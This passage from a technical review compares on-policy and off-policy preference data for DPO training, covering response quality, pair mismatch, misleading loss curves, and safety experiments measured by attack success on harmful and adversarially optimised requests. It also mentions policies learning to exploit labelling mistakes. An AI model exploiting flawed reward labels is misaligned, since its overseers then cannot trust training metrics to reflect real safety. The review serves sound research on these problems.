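| Qwen's responses | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Own responses | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Own responses with Qwen's opening | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Llama did about as well when trained on Qwen's responses as on its own. Qwen's responses produced 95% of the AlpacaEval gain that Llama's own did, and the Arena-Hard scores differed by 0.1. Gemma scored 2–3 points lower with Qwen's responses than with its own.

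Wang and colleagues suggest that distance matters less for a model with little post-training. Quality could explain the result equally well, since Mistral-Base probably wrote the weakest responses of the three models and so had the most to gain. The experiment can't separate these explanations because distance and quality changed together. Qwen's responses scored higher on ArmoRM, at 0.151 compared with 0.144 for Llama's and 0.147 for Gemma's, but they were also further from the policies. Their average per-token weight, as defined in WPO, was 0.60 under Llama and 0.54 under Gemma, compared with 1.01 and 0.91 for the policies' own samples.

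The choice of stronger model also mattered. Gemma's win rate was 65.9% with responses from Llama-3.3-70B, about the same as with Qwen's, but only 57.2% with responses from Athene-70B, 11 points lower than with Gemma's own. For the 2B version of Gemma, the win rate was nearly the same with Qwen's responses (50.7%) as with its own (50.4%).

### Borrowing only the opening

The last row of the table shows the method that Wang and colleagues propose. Qwen writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of each response, and the policy writes the rest. The opening often determines what kind of answer follows. In one example, the policy declined to describe a specific event, but after the opening "A few years ago" it described one in detail, and ArmoRM gave that response a higher score. (If the policy made the event up, declining may have been the better answer.)

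With Gemma, a four-token opening raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.150, most of the way to Qwen's 0.151. Openings longer than about ten tokens raised the score only a little more and lowered the per-token weight further. Win rates were highest with openings of 2 to 10 tokens.

The per-token weight fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, but this may understate the distance. If the policy would use Qwen's opening once in 10,000 responses, the opening would lower the average log-probability per token of a 300-token response by at most $\log(10{,}000)/300 \approx 0.03$. A classifier could still learn to use the opening to distinguish the data from the policy's own samples almost every time.

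The sampling temperature also inflates the weight. Wang and colleagues sampled the continuations at temperature 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary on-policy data, to make them more consistent with the policy. A lower temperature favours probable tokens, which raises the weight but takes the samples further from what the policy writes at temperature 1. When they used 0.8 for both, the weight was 0.86. Gemma's win rate was 70.6%, still above the 68.4% it reached with its own responses, so the borrowed opening helped even without the lower temperature.

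Gemma also rewrote Qwen's full responses in its own words. The rewritten responses scored as high as Qwen's, but their weight was only 0.68, and DPO on them worked no better than DPO on Gemma's own samples. With the WPO loss, which gives less weight to improbable pairs, the rewritten responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 75.7%, the highest in the study. So at least some of the benefit of high-quality responses depends on how the loss treats improbable text.

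### Right-or-wrong answers and open-ended tasks

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy data using the same loss and the same number of pairs. The off-policy responses came from the pools of models used to build UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. The on-policy responses came from the starting model, and a 27B reward model labelled the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

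| Starting model and dataset | Before training | Other models' responses | Own responses | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

On average, the two pure sources (the model's own responses and other models' responses) are always within a point of each other, but the gaps are larger on some tasks. When Li and Khashabi trained Llama on UltraFeedback's prompts, its own responses gave a higher win rate on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0 points). The other models' responses did better on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (3.3 points).

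They had predicted that on-policy data would help mostly on tasks where answers are right or wrong and make little difference on open-ended tasks. The results fit that prediction, but the evidence is weak because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small. With 100 prompts and a win rate of 30%, the standard error would be 4.6 points, more than either of the differences on open-ended tasks. On-policy data doesn't always do better in mathematics, either. When Yan and colleagues trained a 33B model on mathematics problems, fully off-policy pairs tied with on-policy pairs on one of the two tests.

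The half-and-half mixture did best in all four rows and also beat HyPO by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Coverage may be one reason, because half of the data covers the policy's usual responses and the other half can supply ones it rarely writes.

Another possible reason is variety, because UltraFeedback's responses come from many models. Making Llama's own responses more varied didn't help. Asking Llama to vary them lowered the win rate to 21.4%, below its level before training, and raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered it from 26.9% to 26.2%. But Llama's responses were also worse than the mixture's, averaging −9.4 on the reward model even at temperature 1, compared with −3.4 for the mixture. Quality could therefore explain the mixture's advantage just as well as variety or coverage could.

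Li and Khashabi then trained on selected parts of UltraFeedback. Choosing the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than choosing the most "on-policy" pairs. However, they measured how on-policy a pair was by the total log-probability of its two responses, which favours short and bland text. The comparison shows that this is a poor way to select data, but a better measure of distance might still work.

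### Which side of the pair has to be good?

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Part of their argument uses the formula given earlier, in which DPO multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $(\pi_c/\pi_r)^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a response can be excellent, weak or terrible, and that the chosen responses are 90% excellent, 5% weak and 5% terrible. One set of rejected responses is 10% excellent, 80% weak and 10% terrible, and another is 10% excellent, 10% weak and 80% terrible. If the reference policy writes all three kinds equally often and $\beta = 1$, DPO's optimum is 94% excellent with either set. Making the rejected responses worse doesn't change that share here, because the two sets differ only in kinds of response that are rare among the chosen responses.

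They also analyse what happens when the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the policy. While the log-ratios are small, the weight $w$ in the DPO gradient is about 0.5 for every pair, so the update pushes towards the average chosen response and away from the average rejected one. But for samples from the policy itself, the average push is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

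Only the chosen side remains, and its push is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The small variations in $w$ between pairs add a KL penalty, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

An experiment with Tulu-3-8B-SFT is consistent with this. On UltraFeedback's prompts, DPO with rejected responses freshly sampled from the policy reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the results were 19.0% and 18.7%. Pairing a stronger model's answers with the policy's own rejected answers may therefore do little more than train the policy to imitate the stronger model.

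To test the effect of quality directly, Pan and colleagues ranked five existing responses to each UltraFeedback prompt using the same 27B reward model as Li and Khashabi. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response from second-best to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. The average rejected score changed more (5.3 points) than the average chosen score (4.0 points), so a smaller change in quality doesn't explain the smaller effect.

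Improving only the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected response. When the researchers held the average gap roughly constant, better chosen responses still raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points. When they held the chosen responses constant and widened the gap, the win rate rose by only about 1 point. But they didn't measure or control for the responses' distance from the policy, and the better responses may have come from different models than the worse ones.

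The same study tested using a small amount of on-policy data. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the policy wrote eight responses, and the best one replaced one of the two responses in the existing pair.

| Chosen responses | No policy samples | 10% of pairs | 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Lower quality | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

Using policy samples in a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate by almost 5 points when the rest of the data was good, but by only 2 points when it wasn't. This suggests that on-policy data adds to good off-policy data but doesn't make up for poor data. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by about a point with the high-quality data, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the data being closer to the policy. The paper describes the policy's samples as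 rejected responses, but its algorithm puts a sample on the chosen side if it scores higher than the original chosen response, so response quality and the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses may have changed too.

### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that the chosen response doesn't have to be better than what the policy can already write. They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of responses from two small models of the same family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. They compared this with Tülu 3's original preference data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and Tulu-3-8B-SFT scores 57.2 before preference training.

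| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

All of the small models' responses are off-policy, while the original Tülu 3 data includes some samples from the policy. GPT-4o also rated Tülu 3's chosen responses higher, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98 for Qwen 3B's. The Qwen pairs still did slightly better. Part of the reason may be the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, since the small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, which produces obviously bad rejected responses. The chosen responses were also longer in the Qwen 3B data, averaging 709 tokens compared with 444 in Tülu 3's.

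This happens because DPO learns from the difference between the two responses. If Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B make the same mistake equally often, DPO raises the mistake's probability as often as it lowers it, and the effects roughly cancel. The policy is left to learn what the 3B model does more often than the 1.5B model, such as reasoning in steps or getting the answer right. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone doesn't cancel out shared mistakes, so the policy learns the 3B model's mistakes as well.

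DPO can teach a model that more of a feature is better, and the model can then use that feature far more than any response in the data does. Geng and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with almost every word as a heading. When they reversed the labels, DPO lowered the average to 1.1.

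Their other tests gave more modest gains. In one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses and its 3B sibling wrote the rejected ones. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. This reverses the situation that Pan and colleagues analysed. There, the rejected responses came from the policy and all the learning came from the chosen side. Here, the chosen responses come from the policy, so by the same argument nearly all of the initial push should come from the rejected side. (The cancellation isn't exact, because the researchers used greedy decoding.)

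Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. A teacher with 70% accuracy has a cosine of 0.59 with the true direction, and a teacher with 60% accuracy has 0.31, so their difference has a component of 0.28 in the true direction, even if the student is already better than both. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but with so many dimensions these are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors and do little harm at first. For a student with 80% accuracy and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve it, provided that training stops in time.

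In language models, a difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses isn't always enough to improve the policy. The researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models. Results improved as this gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on responses from the 72B model paired with those from the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than before training, although these responses were among the best available. The probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, so DPO may have been suppressing good behaviour along with bad. This resembles Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs of excellent responses from a late checkpoint barely improved the starting policy.

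These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who used the same starting model and found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered much more than the gap. Both could be right over different ranges. Geng and colleagues found that chosen quality stopped mattering much once it reached the policy's own level, and some of UltraFeedback's older models may be below that level. The gaps that Pan and colleagues compared may also all have been large enough that the benefit of widening them had levelled off.

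Olmo 3, a released model, was trained on data that includes Qwen pairs with the same kind of contrast. But the chosen responses in those pairs come from a capable 32B model, so Olmo 3 shows that developers rely on a contrast in model size without showing that they do without strong responses.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) improves the chosen responses a small model generates by favouring tokens that preference training had made more probable in it. A larger model first learns to imitate these responses, then trains with DPO, using them as the chosen responses and its own samples as the rejected ones. With a 3B model generating the chosen responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 32.3% to 43.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and Llama3-8B-Instruct from 28.1% to 38.3%. Imitating ordinary samples from the same small models gave 33.0% and 28.7%. The 7B model gained more when the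 model generating the responses was closer to it in size, but such a model is also more capable, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the data's distance from the policy.

### How far training lets the policy move

The best source also depends on how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared six settings by combining two starting points with three sources of responses. The policy either started as it was or first went through fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen responses. Training then used the dataset's responses, the best and worst of six samples from the initial model, or a random pair of those samples. (They call the initial model's samples "off-policy", although these are on-policy when training starts.)

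The experiments covered DPO and three other algorithms in all six settings, with nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ in each. The starting models were a Llama 8B model from the Tülu 3 project and Mistral-7B-Instruct. On Magpie-Air, a dataset written by the stronger Llama-8B-Instruct, most algorithms did best with the dataset's responses. On UltraFeedback, most did best with the initial model's samples.

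Data quality probably explains much of this reversal. Fine-tuning the Tülu model on Magpie-Air's chosen responses raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.1% to 23.0%, while fine-tuning it on UltraFeedback's lowered it to 9.8%. But the datasets also have different prompts, and UltraFeedback has many more writers. Magpie-Air may also be closer to the Tülu policy, since a model from the same family wrote it. Without measuring the distance, we can't rule out that closeness contributed to Magpie-Air's better results.

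The effect of $\beta$ is easier to interpret because the researchers varied it with the same model and dataset. They trained the Tülu model on Magpie-Air with their own algorithm, QRPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, the initial model's samples gave better results than the dataset's responses. With $\beta = 0.003$, which lets the policy move much further, those responses gave the best results of all.

QRPO's objective suggests why. It replaces a response's reward with $R_q(y)$, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. This is never more than 1, so it limits how much more probable any response can become at the optimum:

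$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{R_q(y)/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Training can make a kind of answer at most about 10 times as common with $\beta = 0.1$, and about 333 times as common with $\beta = 0.003$. Suppose the stronger model often gives a kind of answer that the starting policy gives once in 1,000 responses. However good that kind of answer is, it can make up at most 1% of the trained policy's responses with the larger $\beta$, but up to a third with the smaller. Distant responses are therefore more useful when training allows the policy to move towards them. Matrenok and colleagues caution that regularization as weak as $\beta = 0.003$ suits narrow tasks and may be unstable in large training runs that target many abilities.

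### What changed besides the writer

No study here varied distance alone. The table lists the main comparisons, with the other properties that changed or that the researchers didn't match.

| Study | Who wrote the data | What else changed | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-Base | Qwen2.5-72B or the policy | Quality | Qwen |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama and Gemma | Qwen2.5-72B or the policy | Quality | The policy, by 0.1 to 2.6 points |
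| Li and Khashabi, Llama | A pool of models or the policy | Quality, variety, contrast within pairs | The policy on mathematics and code, the pool on open-ended tasks, a mixture overall |
| Pan and colleagues | Other models, with or without some policy samples | Contrast within pairs, possibly chosen quality | With policy samples |
| Geng and colleagues | Two small Qwen models or the Tülu 3 mix | Quality, contrast, length, variety | About equal |
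| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | A much smaller model or one closer in size, for the chosen side | Quality | The one closer in size |
| Matrenok and colleagues, Magpie-Air | Llama-8B-Instruct or the initial model | Quality | Llama-8B-Instruct, for most algorithms |
| Matrenok and colleagues, UltraFeedback | A pool of models or the initial model | Quality, variety | The initial model, for most algorithms |

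## Can gains from off-policy data be misleading?

They can, although gains from on-policy data can be misleading too. A gain is misleading if a metric improves while the behaviour developers wanted to change doesn't. That metric might be the training loss, the share of pairs the policy ranks correctly, or a general benchmark score. Suppose a developer runs DPO to make a model refuse harmful requests. The loss falls from 0.69 to nearly zero and the model answers exam questions as well as before, but it still complies with just as many harmful requests. The developer would find this out only by sending it harmful requests and reading the responses.

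### Safety training with seven kinds of pairs

The most detailed evidence comes from *More is Less*, where Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose responses came from models in the Alpaca family. They built the pairs in seven ways, using the same prompts each time. They then sent each resulting model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

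| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's chosen response, model's own | 64 | 51 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's, model's own | 56 | 53 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger open model's, model's own | 50 | 47 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best and worst from six models | 26 | 39 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
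| Best and worst from eleven models | 30 | 25 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| SafeRLHF's original pairs, human labels | 27 | 22 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 16 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 16% with pairs of its own responses and 56% with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are 4 and 5 points, so chance can't explain the 40-point difference. Chance could explain some smaller differences, such as 16% against 26%, but the models' own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts from HH-RLHF.

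With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, while with the model's own pairs it stayed fairly high and fell slowly. A developer choosing between the two runs by loss would have picked the one trained on GPT-4o's responses, which produced the much less safe model.

The paper doesn't report attack success rates before DPO, so we can't tell whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe, had no effect, or helped less than the alternatives.

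The general benchmark scores are weaker evidence of a misleading gain, because they come from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56–58% over five tests in those runs, however the researchers built the pairs. The researchers tested no model on both the general and the safety benchmarks, so the results show only that a recipe that works for general training can fail for safety. Models with the same average can also differ on individual tests. Mistral-7B v0.3 averaged 50% with both GPT-4o's responses and its own, but with the GPT-4o pairs it scored 11 points higher on TruthfulQA and 6 points lower on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

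The advantage of a model's own responses over a large pool depends on trusting GPT-4o as the judge of safety. The researchers also reported the share of responses that contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, where lower is better. On that measure, the eleven-model pool gave the best or tied-best result for every model, and for Llama-2-7B the model's own pairs (66%) were no better than the GPT-4o pairs (64%). GPT-4o's judgement is probably more reliable, since a model can refuse in other words. After training on the six-model pool, 89% of Mistral-7B v0.1's responses had no stock phrase, but GPT-4o gave only 3% the top score for harm.

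### Distance from the policy or mismatch within pairs?

Wang and colleagues suggest that data works better for safety when it resembles the policy's own output. Their results with SafeRLHF's original pairs are hard to reconcile with this. Other models wrote both responses in each pair, yet training on those pairs gave a lower attack success rate than any of the three mixed recipes on all six models.

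The most useful comparison is between the original SafeRLHF pairs and pairs that keep the same prompts and chosen responses but replace the rejected response with the model's own. Half of the responses in the second set come from the policy, so its off-policy gap can't be more than 0.5. The gap for the original pairs could be close to 1, though it may not have been that large, because the models had already been fine-tuned on SafeRLHF examples and the paper doesn't measure it. Yet the replacement raised the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%. If distance were the main problem, adding the policy's own responses would be unlikely to make the result so much worse.

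Distance also poorly explains the results from the pools of models. Each model wrote one in six of the candidate responses in the smaller pool and one in eleven in the larger pool, yet the larger pool gave a lower average attack success rate (22% compared with 28%).

A mismatch between the two responses in a pair explains the results better. When the policy writes only the rejected responses, DPO may teach it to avoid its own style rather than to avoid harm. The policy may also have learned to avoid its own style in Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments. When one model writes both responses, style is much less useful for predicting which one was preferred.

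The labels could also explain the results. The three worst recipes labeled responses by their source alone, without comparing them. In the other four, a person or a reward model compared the two responses. Suppose the fine-tuned model already refuses 60% of harmful requests and GPT-4o refuses all of them. Then 60% of the pairs contain two refusals, and DPO lowers the probability of the model's own refusals. The labels could be even worse with SafeRLHF's chosen responses, because annotators picked the better of two responses that may both have been harmful. If the chosen response was harmful and the model's own response was a refusal, the pair would train the model to comply.

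Testing these explanations would require using a reward model to label pairs made from GPT-4o's responses and the policy's. The paper describes this variant, but its tables don't include it.

### What separability measures

To study the mismatch, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0, but on the model's own pairs the scores overlapped.

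This classifier has the same form as a C2ST, but it measures distance from the policy only when the policy wrote all the rejected responses. The policy did write them in the GPT-4o pairs, so high separability there means that GPT-4o's responses are far from the policy's. In SafeRLHF's original pairs, the classifier separates preferred Alpaca responses from less preferred ones. The policy wrote neither, so high separability means only that the two groups differ greatly from each other.

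Across the six models and the datasets, attack success rates were highest when the classifier's loss was very low, fell to their lowest at moderate loss, and rose again when the loss was high. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that moderately separable pairs work best. If the pairs are too easy to separate, the policy learns style, and if they are too hard, the labels may be noisy or the responses too similar to teach anything about safety.

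That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The points on the plot come from the same few recipes applied to six models, so they are far fewer than forty independent observations. Recipes that label responses by their source are also the most likely to produce separable pairs, so poor labels could explain the high attack success rates where pairs are most separable.

The DPO loss does give a reason why easily separated pairs might teach little. As in the earlier example of improbable responses, small changes to each token's probability can bring a pair's loss close to zero. A modest shift in style could be enough, and the pair would then have almost no weight in training, even if it also contained a lesson about safety.

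*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety training for reasoning models, where the shortcuts are in the prompts. Words such as "exploit" often appear in requests that a model should refuse, so the model learns to refuse prompts that contain them. The loss collapses early, leaving little training signal for learning what makes a request harmful.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue that the policy was using. They started with pairs of SafeRLHF's chosen responses and the model's own, which gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, removing stray markers and list symbols gave 60%, and keeping only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test prompts, none of these rates is clearly different from 51%. Style could still be the cause, because each control removed only one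 cue. Sun and colleagues showed that a classifier can identify a model from its word choice even after the formatting is removed.

### Pairs from two fixed models

Curci and colleagues studied the same problem outside safety, using pairs in which a larger model always wrote the chosen response and a smaller one always wrote the rejected response. If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, picking the response with headings, or picking at random when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 70% of the time. This difference doesn't average out as the dataset grows. In a pool of models ranked by a judge, the model that uses more headings writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so the cue is less reliable.

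One experiment replaced the responses in the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with responses from fixed pairs of models. The original data, which used many models and a judge, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. On a test of following instructions, the original data raised the score by 7.8 points and the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.3. Yet during training the fixed pairs produced higher reward margins (the scaled difference between chosen and rejected log-ratios) and ranked the pairs more accurately, so the gains on these training measures were clearly misleading. Both responses in each fixed pair came from outside models, so here too the mismatch is within pairs.

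The original data also had better labels, since a judge compared the responses. To check whether this mattered, Curci and colleagues used more generators but still no judge, and most of the models they tested recovered part of the loss. These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who saw gains as large with data from two small Qwen models as with the Tülu 3 data. Curci and colleagues mostly trained different and smaller models, and it isn't clear which difference between the studies explains the conflict.

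A developer can try to remove cues about a response's source by having the policy write both the preferred and the rejected responses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) does this for safety data by sampling several responses from a model that has had no specific safety training, then preferring those that are both harmless and informative. This is meant to avoid reinforcing short refusals that the model would rarely write by itself and could learn as a shortcut.

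### Hallucinations that survive training

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, argue that off-policy data can leave a model's most common errors in place. They study models that answer questions about images. Suppose a model is asked how many dogs are in a picture of two dogs, and its most likely answer is "3". Training on a reference answer raises the probability of that answer's wording, but the model may also be able to produce other correct wordings that aren't in the data. The paper's theorem concerns whether "3" stays more probable than those other wordings.

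The theorem holds under its assumptions, but the result is much weaker than it sounds. The proof covers only a single next token, trained by imitation, with only the model's last layer changing. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 50%, "2" and "two" 20% each, and all other tokens 10% combined. The training answer is "2". One large gradient step changes the probabilities to about 30% for "3", 16% for "two" and 44% for "2". As the theorem predicts, "3" is still ahead of "two", but the model now gives the correct answer, "2", because the theorem excludes the token being trained on. The paper also states that the gap between "3" and "two" can't shrink, but that inequality has the wrong sign, since the gap here falls from 30 points to 14.

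The theorem also omits the rejected response. In the experiments, the rejected responses in both the "on-policy" and "off-policy" data were the model's own hallucinations, so DPO always trained the model against its own errors. Only the chosen responses differed. Yu and colleagues first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one round with reference answers as the chosen responses. In the next round, they used either the model's own correct responses, which a classifier selected, or reference answers again. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations.

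| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 61 |
| One round with reference answers | 48.7 | 50 |
| Another round with reference answers | 24.3 | 48 |
| Another round with the model's own correct responses | 13.7 | 34 |

Training on the model's own responses gave better results on both tests. But training on the reference answers still halved hallucinations in image descriptions (Object HalBench) in the second round, which contradicts the claim that such data can't correct them. On MMHal-Bench, which asks more varied questions, the hallucination rate hardly changed in that round, and the average quality score fell slightly, from 2.53 to 2.40 on a scale up to 6. A developer who checked only image descriptions would have overestimated the improvement. However, MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so its standard errors are about 5 points.

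The comparison again confounds the data's distance from the policy with a mismatch between the sources of the two responses in each pair. The reference answers came from another source and the rejected responses from the model, as in the worst recipes for safety. The study has no pairs in which both responses came from outside the model, so it doesn't show whether those would have worked better.

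### A falling loss can leave the ranking unchanged

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) shows that DPO's loss can fall far without making the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −300 under the reference policy and the rejected one has −250. Training raises the chosen response to −290 and lowers the rejected one to −270. The difference in log-ratios is 30, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is only 0.05. The pair would count as correct on a training dashboard, even though the rejected response is still $e^{20}$ times as probable as the chosen one.

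In general, if the rejected response starts out $e^c$ times as probable as the chosen one, the ranking becomes correct only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ higher than the preferred one. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO corrects the ranking only once its loss on that pair falls below 0.31 for $c = 10$, or 0.007 for $c = 50$. "Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" reports that the average loss fell steadily when Pythia-2.8B was trained on HH-RLHF. But when the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on other pairs. Popular chat models, including ones trained with RLHF, also ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference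 datasets.

Even perfect training can leave some pairs ranked wrongly. If 75% of people prefer the chosen response, perfect training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies its odds against the rejected one by $3^{10}$, or about $e^{11}$. Any pair with $c$ above 11 should then stay in the wrong order, because the KL penalty outweighs the preference. Response length also affects the ranking. But these effects explain only some of the wrong rankings. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would usually rank 73–99% of pairs correctly, while four released models ranked only 40–54% correctly.

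Better ranking doesn't guarantee better responses either. Early in training, Pythia's ranking accuracy and its win rate against the reference policy rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the problem. Tang and colleagues likewise found that the policies that ranked pairs best didn't write the best responses. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between two versions of a method derived from DPO, where one was better at classifying familiar kinds of pairs and the other wrote better responses. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat their experiment with fresh samples from the policy, so it isn't evidence that off-policy data causes ranking accuracy and win rate to diverge.

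A test on existing responses can miss harm in the responses a model writes itself. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares the average harm of responses in a fixed dataset with that of the responses a model writes to the same prompts. The difference is at most a multiple of the total variation between the dataset and the model. If harm is either 0 or 1, the difference can't be larger than the total variation itself. For example, if 5% of the dataset's responses are harmful, a total variation of 0.1 means that at most 15% of the model's responses are harmful, while a total variation of 0.95 allows any rate up to 100%. The total variation between two models' responses is often that large, so the bound usually guarantees very little. It doesn't show that a model far from the data is harmful, but it does show that a developer needs to test the model's own responses.

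### On-policy training can mislead as well

Fresh samples still need labels, and a policy can learn to exploit labeling mistakes. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy safety training on two Qwen2.5 base models. The off-policy methods used a fixed dataset of compliant responses and refusals. The on-policy methods sampled responses from the policy and scored them with a small reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harm. A hybrid method used both kinds of data.

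The table compares DPO with GRPO, and then three versions of a loss based on the Pearson divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. It gives attack success rates on AdvBench requests with added text that an algorithm optimized to break the model's defences, and on SALAD, a broader safety benchmark. IFEval measures how well a model follows harmless instructions. All figures are percentages.

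| Training | 7B, AdvBench | 7B, SALAD | 7B, IFEval | 1.5B, AdvBench | 1.5B, SALAD | 1.5B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, off-policy | 37.2 | 78.9 | 54.8 | 86.0 | 62.3 | 35.7 |
| GRPO, on-policy | 62.2 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 2.5 |
| Pearson, off-policy | 0.0 | 16.2 | 55.3 | 13.6 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Pearson, on-policy | 1.5 | 17.0 | 43.5 | 93.1 | 75.2 | 30.2 |
| Pearson, hybrid | 0.0 | 14.7 | 55.2 | 13.3 | 48.4 | 36.2 |

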